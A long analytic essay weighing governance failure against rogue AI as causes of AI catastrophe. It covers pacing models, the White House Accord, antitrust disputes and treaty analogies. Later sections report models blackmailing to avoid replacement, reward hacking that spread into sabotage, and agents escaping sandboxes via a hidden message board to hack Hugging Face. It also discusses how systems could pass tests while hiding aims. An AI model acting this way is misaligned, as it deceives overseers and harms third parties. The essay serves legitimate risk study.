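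Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed in this example, the two thresholds would fall from 5% and 50% to 2% and 20%. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because companies often use a model internally before they release it, and a firm could build a lead before its rival noticed. With the numbers above, pacing is stable only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is less than about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators see their internal work.

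The results are less reassuring for the public than for the firms. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so at a risk of 4% a year both would race, even if the disaster would kill millions of people who had no say. They may also put off pausing until safety research is so far behind that waiting for it to catch up costs them more than it is worth to them. In the example, both firms would pause for up to 2.3 years, but they would keep racing if safety research needed longer.

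### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* presents a numerical model of an agreement among three laboratories. Its starting assumptions come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the transition from AI that automates the engineering behind AI models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan stresses that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

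Each laboratory in the model chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Delay is valuable because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows almost to a halt, two respond as they like | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs between laboratories | 57% |
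| A common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One laboratory's restraint achieves about 27% of what a common rule would. The resulting fall of 18 percentage points is still not trivial, and it suggests that a company acting alone can make a difference. However, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were smaller compared with what each laboratory would earn anyway, a modest slowdown by one would lead the others to speed up.

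Gan also calculates how much a month's delay must reduce accumulated hazard before a laboratory will accept the delay. The threshold is 0.25 points under a common rule and 8.3 points in a race, where the fear of losing the prize accounts for 7.5 points. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the racing threshold falls to 1.7 points, and a common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

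The most effective rule in the table is close to a total stop for nearly six years, which no government has come near accepting. A rule limited to a one-year delay leaves the risk at almost one in two. The benefit of delay also depends entirely on safety researchers learning something useful in the extra time. Without that assumption, Gan finds that delay only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, and that even laboratories under a common rule would not slow down.

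### The call to pace the frontier

By the autumn of 2026, many people in the industry had said publicly that they wanted to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

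Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with evaluators. Outside evaluation is the measure that the Fudenberg and Koh model supports, because it shortens the time a company can get ahead without being detected.

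*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. It accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) disputes Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. An evaluator invited in by a company can report a broken promise but has no such power behind it.

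Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. Altman did delay OpenAI's, saying the company first had to be able to "make confident safety decisions", although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

### The antitrust dispute

The economic models leave out the possibility that an agreement between companies to slow down would be illegal. Since 1890, American law has prohibited competitors from agreeing to restrict trade, and a joint promise to hold back better products closely resembles a cartel's promise to hold back supply. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one, as the Associated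 Press reported that month in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

The lawsuit in that headline came on 18 September, within a week of the essay's publication. Chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. American courts usually want evidence that competitors actually agreed on something, not just that they said similar things. But even a weak case gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against joining the talks.

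Opponents of an antitrust waiver doubt that the companies need one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another way of organising safety talks until the US government provides leadership. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Justice Department guidance already lets officials weigh the benefits of certain joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. Gan thinks it makes sense to treat limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices, though his model does not prove that an exemption would be harmless.

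Antitrust law is therefore a smaller obstacle to companies sharing safety methods than to their agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI. Congress could remove the obstacle by setting the limit itself, because the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with one another.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump compared to a constitution. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of control:

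1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, and that stop them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties, does not limit the speed of AI development, and does not require the companies to publish the auditors' findings, though it mentions that laws might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

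Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up. It could still reduce the danger if it led companies to do more safety research. In his scenario, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every laboratory's computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, a slightly larger reduction than one laboratory achieves by nearly stopping. The reduction would be larger still, but the laboratories respond by racing harder, putting 75% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%. The accord does not require any particular amount of safety research, so companies would have to choose to do more.

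### Bills without a law

A law could impose the penalties that the accord lacks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (the newsletter Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a more drastic bill, which Reason described in November.

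| Proposal | What it would do about a race |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |
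| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development |

None of them was law as of 4 December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the common rule in Gan's model, and it has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the whole dangerous period in Gan's scenario. In November Amodei also called for legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement, though he still regarded a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable. So the head of a leading developer now supports a legal speed limit in principle, but it is less clear whether he would support one strict enough to make Anthropic lose its position.

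### Talks between governments

An American law would not bind Chinese companies. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue and an incident channel through which they can warn each other. President Trump said he and President Xi agreed at their November meeting that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. Neither government has announced a limit on the pace of AI development.

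Britain has proposed a wider agreement. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The compact is still a plan, and its four subjects do not include the speed of AI development. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so slow negotiations could delay British rules.

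In an analysis published before the autumn's talks, Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, gave its reasons for expecting little from such efforts. The United States is home to most of the leading companies and sees no reason to restrict them by treaty when it could do so through its own laws. China cannot accept outsiders inspecting the confidential workings of its models. Regulators everywhere lack the staff and computing power to check what developers tell them. Britain initially gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million to cover two years, which was less than the big laboratories spend in a week. Governments also disagree about basic facts, which makes an agreement hard to enforce because its members may not agree on whether anyone has broken it.

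The institute thought that serious rules might come only after a crisis had made inaction worse than cooperation. The events of 2026 partly support this, since the calls for a slowdown followed the attack by OpenAI's agents. That attack hurt nobody, which suggests that a fairly small incident can start governments talking, though they have not yet accepted a limit.

### A treaty that worked and one that failed

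In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop using them almost entirely, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

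Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade in ozone-depleting gases with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch. Cheating could also be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action.

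The United States had good reason to cut ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol even if no other country did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, discusses government figures that put the cost to the country at about $21 billion and the benefit of acting alone at nearly $1.4 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer. The protocol therefore did not have to overcome the kind of prisoner's dilemma that racing companies face.

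The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections, so it depended on trust. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

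Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that until he visited American sites in 1991, he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too. Without inspections, a country could cheat without being caught and also persuade itself that its rival was cheating.

| | CFCs | Soviet biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief in the danger** | Strong among the main producing countries by 1987 | Outweighed by suspicion of the United States | Common among developers, uneven among governments |
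| **Ways to check** | Air samples from around the world | None in the treaty | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| **Cost of cheating** | Restrictions on trade | A complaint that the Soviet Union could veto | None under the accord; governments could withhold chips |
| **What a country gives up** | Products with substitutes | A weapon its rivals had renounced | A large commercial and military advantage |

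AI resembles CFCs mainly in that a few companies dominate production. The most advanced models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few firms can make, so governments can count the chips and withhold them. But a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, just as a vaccine factory can look like a weapons plant. Advanced AI also has no substitute that would give a country the same advantages without the risk. Placing inspectors inside the laboratories would make AI more like the ozone case, but China has found this measure the hardest to accept.

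### Who benefits from talk of a race

Some critics object that the idea of an unavoidable race is useful to the companies running it. The companies can use it to defeat regulation by arguing that any rule that slows American developers would help China. Chatham House notes that people often answer calls for a slowdown with this argument, and that the US administration has tried to shield the industry from regulation. Companies can also use the danger to argue for rules that only rich firms can afford to follow. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who agree on little else but both warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down.

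These critics are right that the companies have an interest in the argument, but it may still be correct. Neither model in this section supports the conclusion that regulation is pointless because rivals will keep racing. Gan finds that a rule binding every laboratory achieves far more than one company's restraint, so real pressure to race would strengthen the case for such a rule. A company is using the argument selectively if it cites the race when weakening its own safeguards, then lobbies against a rule that would also bind its rivals.

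The worry about entrenchment is harder to answer because it depends on the agreement's terms. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, when one firm starts ahead, stable pacing requires the leader to slow down until the follower catches up. Amodei promises nearly the reverse in his September essay, where he says coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In his later essay, he supports both talks with China and continued controls on exports to it. An agreement that fixes the present ranking would require the companies and countries that are behind to stay there, which gives them the most reason to refuse it or cheat.

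## The case that AI acting on its own is the greater danger

Researchers who consider rogue AI the greater danger think nobody knows how to build a superhuman AI system that does what people want. A perfect agreement between companies and governments would not solve that problem. These researchers accept that competition makes matters worse, but they expect that even a patient developer with no rivals would lose control of such a system.

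In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. Each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. People will be able to afford AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The systems will make plans and understand what they could do with power over people.
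2. People will have strong incentives to build and use these systems.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power against their designers' intentions than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
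6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The first two premises are easier to accept now than when Carlsmith published them in 2021, because companies already sell agents that plan and complete long tasks. Most of the dispute is about the next three.

### Why many aims make power useful

A company that wanted to avoid building a planning agent could divide the work of a chief executive among several simpler systems. Carlsmith imagines one that proposes plans, one that predicts their effect on earnings, one that checks whether a panel of judges would find the plans legal and ethical, and one that hands out the tasks. Together these systems would pursue the company's long-term earnings, even though no single one does. People could do some of the steps, but they would slow the process down, so the company would be under pressure to replace them.

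An agent with the wrong aim doesn't necessarily threaten humanity. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an AI system meant to supply electricity to two towns sends it to only one during certain storms. People may die, but engineers can fix the fault. The system becomes much more dangerous if it breaks into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resists when engineers try to disconnect it. More computing power and freedom from interference would help with almost any aim, so systems with different aims might all seek them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It doesn't require the system to hate people or to value power for its own sake.

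In a harmless example, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. It rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because the team that controlled them tended to win. Nobody had tried to discourage this behavior, so the experiment does not show how hard it would be to prevent.

One objection is that plenty of intelligent people have no interest in power. Carlsmith replies that their interest depends on how hard power is to get. Few people would spend their lives trying to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system far more capable than people might find power almost as easy to get as that cheque.

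The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power is often no more useful for a given aim than moderate power, and that seeking it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply in *Misalignment or misuse?* that this depends on the aim. "Have fun tonight" takes few resources, but "maximise pleasure" has no limit in time or space, so more power always helps. They also expect companies to want agents with open-ended aims, and think a sufficiently superior system could overpower humanity with little loss to itself.

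The last part of that reply makes the argument depend heavily on capability, because a system that would probably fail to take over has good reason not to try. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung themselves call the argument credible but not established, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

### Why training may leave the wrong aim in place

Developers can fail to give an AI system the aim they want by rewarding the wrong thing. An AI player in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it went in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Human feedback can cause the same problem. In one experiment, people rewarded a robot hand for grasping an object, and the hand learned to position itself so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object.

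Developers can also reward exactly the right thing and still get a system with a different aim. Suppose they train a system to find the exit of a maze, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead. Its training scores would be perfect, and nobody would notice the difference until it entered a maze where the arrow was away from the exit.

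In the second part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano worries that training may favour systems that want influence. As a simplified example, suppose a developer compares 1,000 versions of a system. Fifty want to do the task as intended, 50 want influence and understand that good work will earn it, and the other 900 do the task badly. Selecting for good work removes those 900 but cannot separate the two groups of 50. Stricter tests of the same kind would not help, because both groups have a reason to pass them.

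Christiano does not know how often influence-seeking would appear. He worries because many different aims would lead to it, while developers intend only one aim. But developers change a system in small steps, so it might acquire the right aim before it is sophisticated enough to seek influence by performing well. He considers influence-seeking very plausible by default, and less likely but still possible if developers try hard to prevent it.

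### Why good behaviour may prove little

If an AI system understands that its developers would retrain it after a bad test result, it has a reason to behave well during tests, whatever its aims. Bridges and aircraft can pass a safety test by luck, but they don't behave differently because they are being tested.

Carlsmith describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria came across this problem with very simple programs. Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. When he made the tests harder to recognise, they evolved to behave partly at random, so some fast copiers still got through. The organisms could not plan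 or understand what a test was, but Ofria's selection was enough to produce the behaviour because only those that passed survived.

A capable system might keep behaving well for years after its release. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to be useful and look harmless at first. In his scenario, companies and governments come to depend on them. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack eventually causes some automated systems to fail, which makes others fail too. Once people could no longer recover from such a breakdown, the influence-seeking systems would have no further reason to cooperate.

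He also describes a version without any visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Any attempt to restore control would rely on the same forces.

### Why careful institutions might not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the most pessimistic view. In their 2025 book, they describe modern AI systems as grown instead of crafted, because engineers understand the training process but not how the billions of numbers it produces make a system behave as it does. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the methods have to work on the first system that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs.

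*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the book's website, concludes that no team could build a superintelligence with anything like modern methods without causing a catastrophe, and that today's companies would fail even if doing it safely were barely possible. It describes even the more cautious AI companies as reckless. It also argues that cutting corners often helps a firm compete, citing Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015 and remained one of the giants of its industry.

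In the earlier example of developers who did not know how to align a system, careful developers faced a 15% risk of catastrophe and racing ones 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect put both numbers close to 100%, so careful development would barely reduce the risk. In their view, institutions could prevent catastrophe only by stopping everyone from building the system, which they want world leaders to do. They call the present competition a "suicide race". Their disagreement with people who emphasise governance failure is partly about what institutions should do. Rules on testing, staffing and outside evaluation would be enough if the danger came from carelessness, but not if it came from developers not knowing how to align the system.

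Carlsmith is less pessimistic and gives institutions a larger role. He thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious failures and respond with recalls, laws and international agreements. Countries have held back from human cloning, and several built less nuclear power after accidents. He sees three ways this could go wrong: AI might improve too fast for people to learn from each failure, dangerous systems might behave well until it was too late, or safe methods might cost so much that careful developers fell behind. The third is competitive pressure, but the first two could happen even if a single laboratory developed all the world's AI.

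Carlsmith also disagrees with Critch about priorities. Critch thinks the main danger lies in interactions among many people and many AI systems, and he expects much of it to remain even if researchers solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that solving alignment would remove much of the danger, and says he would feel "substantially better" if researchers could reliably align an AI system with the people who designed it.

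Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a reason for caution about Carlsmith's side. An obedient AI powerful enough to dominate humanity would let whoever controlled it dominate humanity, and the two doubt that anyone can be trusted with that much power. They argue that many current alignment methods probably make such misuse easier, because they make AI better at carrying out its users' wishes, including harmful ones. Solving alignment could therefore replace the catastrophic risk of rogue AI with a catastrophic risk of human misuse, which depends much more on institutions.

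### What AI models did in 2025 and 2026

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified rewards. It found sparse evidence that they learn the wrong aim from correct rewards, and no public examples of a misaligned system seeking power. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk. Most regarded the case as at least somewhat speculative, and several said that theory mattered more to them than experiments. There is much more evidence now, some of it from outside the laboratory.

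In 2025, Anthropic tested leading models in fictional workplaces where they were threatened with replacement or their goals conflicted with their employer's. Some leaked secrets or resorted to blackmail. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic described new test cases in which models altered records, hid a change to a program, or disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model.

A separate experiment suggests how such behaviour could arise by accident. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, researchers at Anthropic trained an experimental model on real programming exercises used in developing Claude. They had given it information about how to cheat, and it did. But it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. The researchers could largely prevent these other behaviours by telling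 the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that some of Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

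In October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions, this time on ordinary websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms, and that the incidents occurred both in tests and in the company's internal use. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

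These cases all involve Anthropic, partly because it publishes a lot about its models' failures. Some of the summer's other incidents, including the attack by a swarm of agents, involved OpenAI's models.

### Whether people could still catch a misaligned system

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, describes three chances people have to catch a dangerous system: auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. The report draws on 25 expert interviews about how these safeguards might weaken.

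In its summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the institute says that as AI systems take on longer tasks with more autonomy, how far people can trust them will depend on how well people can oversee them. A longer task gives people more steps to check and gives a system with a hidden aim more chances to act on it.

Good audit results are harder to interpret if the model suspects that it is being tested, but suspicion alone doesn't show that it is hiding anything. A model could use its suspicion to deceive testers only if it could tell tests from real use, because if it were just as suspicious in real use, it would have the same reason to behave well there.

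Repeated testing might also expose such a model. Suppose, for illustration, that it had a hidden aim and revealed it only in the 4% of tests that it didn't recognise as tests. If the tests were independent, 100 of them would have a 98% chance of exposing the aim at least once. But tests from the same laboratory tend to be similar, so a model that recognised one might recognise nearly all of them.

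### How far alignment training carries over

If alignment training worked only in situations like those used in training, developers could not rely on it in new ones, such as an AI's first real opportunity to take power. The experiment on cheating shows that the effects of training can spread well beyond the original exercises, but the behaviour that spread in that case was bad.

Developers can also remove bad behaviour. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in its own survival, and that the company says it has removed the behaviour completely from newer models. But a good score on the blackmail tests does not rule out misbehaviour elsewhere, and Anthropic described the new cases of altered records and hidden changes after reporting this progress.

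Two older studies that Hadshar reviewed suggest the problem could grow as models improve. In one, larger language models, and those with more training on human feedback, were more likely to flatter users and to say they wanted power or wanted to avoid being shut down. In the other, more capable systems with a badly specified goal strayed further from what their designers intended, sometimes abruptly. The models in both studies are long out of date, and the blackmail results show that developers can also reduce such behaviour. But a sudden change would be hard to foresee from tests on weaker systems.

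These findings support a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares draw. Developers can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but the effects of training can spread in ways they did not intend.

### Were these really signs of rogue AI?

The incidents were small, and the models were mostly trying to complete tasks people had given them. Anthropic calls the actions in the hacking tests misaligned but narrow. The models never departed from the exercises, coordinated with other agents or concealed evidence, and in some cases they tried to stop. They were connected to the internet because a person made a mistake, so the incidents were partly ordinary security failures. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that Anthropic has since built a system that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. The company also searched recent internal tests and found no case of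 a model breaking out of its test environment to reach systems it was not supposed to access.

A defender of the power-seeking argument would not be reassured that an AI was pursuing an assigned task, because the argument predicts that a system will use forbidden means to complete its task. Carlsmith's list of warning signs includes hacking and gaining access without permission. The mistaken belief that the test was a simulation also doesn't fully explain what happened. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked the systems, although it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely.

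That finding is good evidence that a model can put a task ahead of avoiding harm. It is weaker evidence for a takeover, because nothing in these incidents shows a model trying to keep power after its task was over or pursuing its own aim for months. The incidents support Carlsmith's third premise more than his fifth.

Another criticism of the invented workplaces is that researchers designed many of them to leave a model few harmless ways to reach its goal, and most office software will never be in that position. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) attribute blackmail by a language model to its training on human writing, not to malice. That writing is full of threats, unequal treaties and forced bargains, and the model reproduces these patterns when a situation resembles them. They think the main danger of advanced AI is that it amplifies human power and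 contradictions faster than institutions can adapt.

Their explanation fits Anthropic's account of where the blackmail came from, but it is not very reassuring, because a model that resists replacement in imitation of people in stories still resists replacement. Sornette and colleagues accept that such behaviour is dangerous even if no feelings or alien aims lie behind it. They also doubt that training can ever remove it completely, though Anthropic's later results put that doubt in question, at least for the situations Anthropic tested.

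Anthropic (2025) argued that the models it had in the summer of 2025 posed no significant risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through their own actions. People who fear rogue AI mostly agree that today's models could not take over, but they worry about later ones. Christiano suggests that if people fix small failures well, there may be no medium-sized ones to warn them before a disaster. He may be right, but this makes the argument difficult to test, because medium-sized failures would be absent both before a catastrophe and if there were no danger.

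A model's aims would be easier to test if researchers had tools that could reliably read them from its internal activity, because they would not have to rely on its behaviour. Carlsmith expects researchers to understand these systems better over time, but he notes that developers can train larger models, and probably sell them, without waiting for that understanding.

### What the argument takes for granted

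In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examine the assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on uncontrollable AI, which they selected after searching two academic databases in September 2024. Many of the papers treated AI as a rival to humans, and often assumed that better performance would eventually produce consciousness or a will of its own. Some calculated the probability of events that nobody has a good way to measure. Almost none discussed what an uncontrollable AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, money and political support. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible risks that should have priority in policy.

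The criticism of the probabilities is fair, because a decimal point can make a guess look like a measurement. The point about consciousness applies to some of the papers but not to the strongest form of the argument. Carlsmith's argument requires only that a system is very capable, can plan and understands its situation, and Ofria's organisms passed his tests without being conscious.

The material requirements of a takeover are a more serious problem, because a system that needs thousands of chips and a power station is easier to stop than one that can run anywhere. Carlsmith discusses how a system might get computing power, money, human help and control of factories. He notes that chip plants cost billions of dollars and that large projects are hard to hide, and he does not think a system that tried to seize power would necessarily succeed. But each of these obstacles gets smaller as people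 automate more of the economy, so delegation under competitive pressure would make a takeover easier.

Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't cover every scientific view. Much of the debate takes place elsewhere, and a search of journal databases would miss essays like Christiano's. They also searched before the experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026, so their charge that the field lacks evidence is now partly out of date.

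### A loss that nobody could undo

Someone could accept that institutional failure is the more likely cause of a catastrophe and still consider rogue AI the greater danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that institutional failure has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that kills 50 million people, while an AI takeover has a 3% chance of killing all eight billion. Institutional failure would then account for 15 million expected deaths and a takeover for 240 million, 16 times as many. People who also care about the generations that would never be born will consider the difference far larger.

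The possibility of recovery matters as much as the number of deaths. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded the aircraft and Boeing changed the software. Most technologies became safe through many such failures. Carlsmith compares a power-seeking system to an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone if it escaped. A laboratory that stored such a virus could not improve its safety by trial and error, and would need much higher standards than people apply to bridges or aircraft. In Christiano's scenario, people who survived the breakdown would still face AI systems too sophisticated for them to remove. Survivors of an ordinary war or industrial disaster can start rebuilding without such an opponent.

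This is a strong reason to take even a fairly unlikely takeover seriously, but it does not make a takeover more likely. The argument also depends on the probability being more than a guess, because otherwise people could put almost any priority ahead of a known danger by imagining a large enough disaster. In the example above, a takeover would cause fewer expected deaths than institutional failure if its probability were below about 0.2%, and no experiment so far can distinguish 0.2% from 3%.

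The argument also assumes that people can recover from institutional failures. They can recover from a financial crash or a blackout, and probably from most wars. They may not recover from a large nuclear war, and they would not recover from gradual disempowerment if they lost the means to reverse it. For those outcomes, which danger is greater depends much more on how likely each pathway is.

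## Which pathway is more likely: shared causes and expert estimates

Judging which pathway is more likely requires assigning each disaster to one of them. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this, but people at OpenAI had left out safeguards that would probably have stopped them. Although the case is small and unusually well documented, it is still hard to say which pathway it belongs to.

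### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to training that began in May. The company was training several research models for internal use and ran their agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can affect. Most of the agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with agents working on other tasks. But the sandboxes could use a shared service for installing software. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. They also found ways to reach the internet through it and told one another how.

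An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not know about the board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents moving through the network. The staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had made a new board.

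The tests measured how well a model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, where they ran their own programs on 41 servers and took full control of at least one. They then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. Staff realised what was happening only after another alert on 19 July.

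Most of the agents already had the correct answers, which they had found through a simpler form of cheating. But they had read a public description of the test and believed that the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version did not, so days of hacking did not raise their scores.

| What the agents did | What people had decided or allowed |
|---|---|
| Communicated across tasks that were meant to be separate | Let sandboxes use one shared service |
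| Reached the internet and told other agents how | Did not pass on what a team saw in May, and let the test continue after the June alert |
| Made a new message board after losing the first | Restarted the tests before they understood what the agents had been doing |
| Broke into other companies' systems to look for answers | Ran the tests without the protections and monitoring they used elsewhere |
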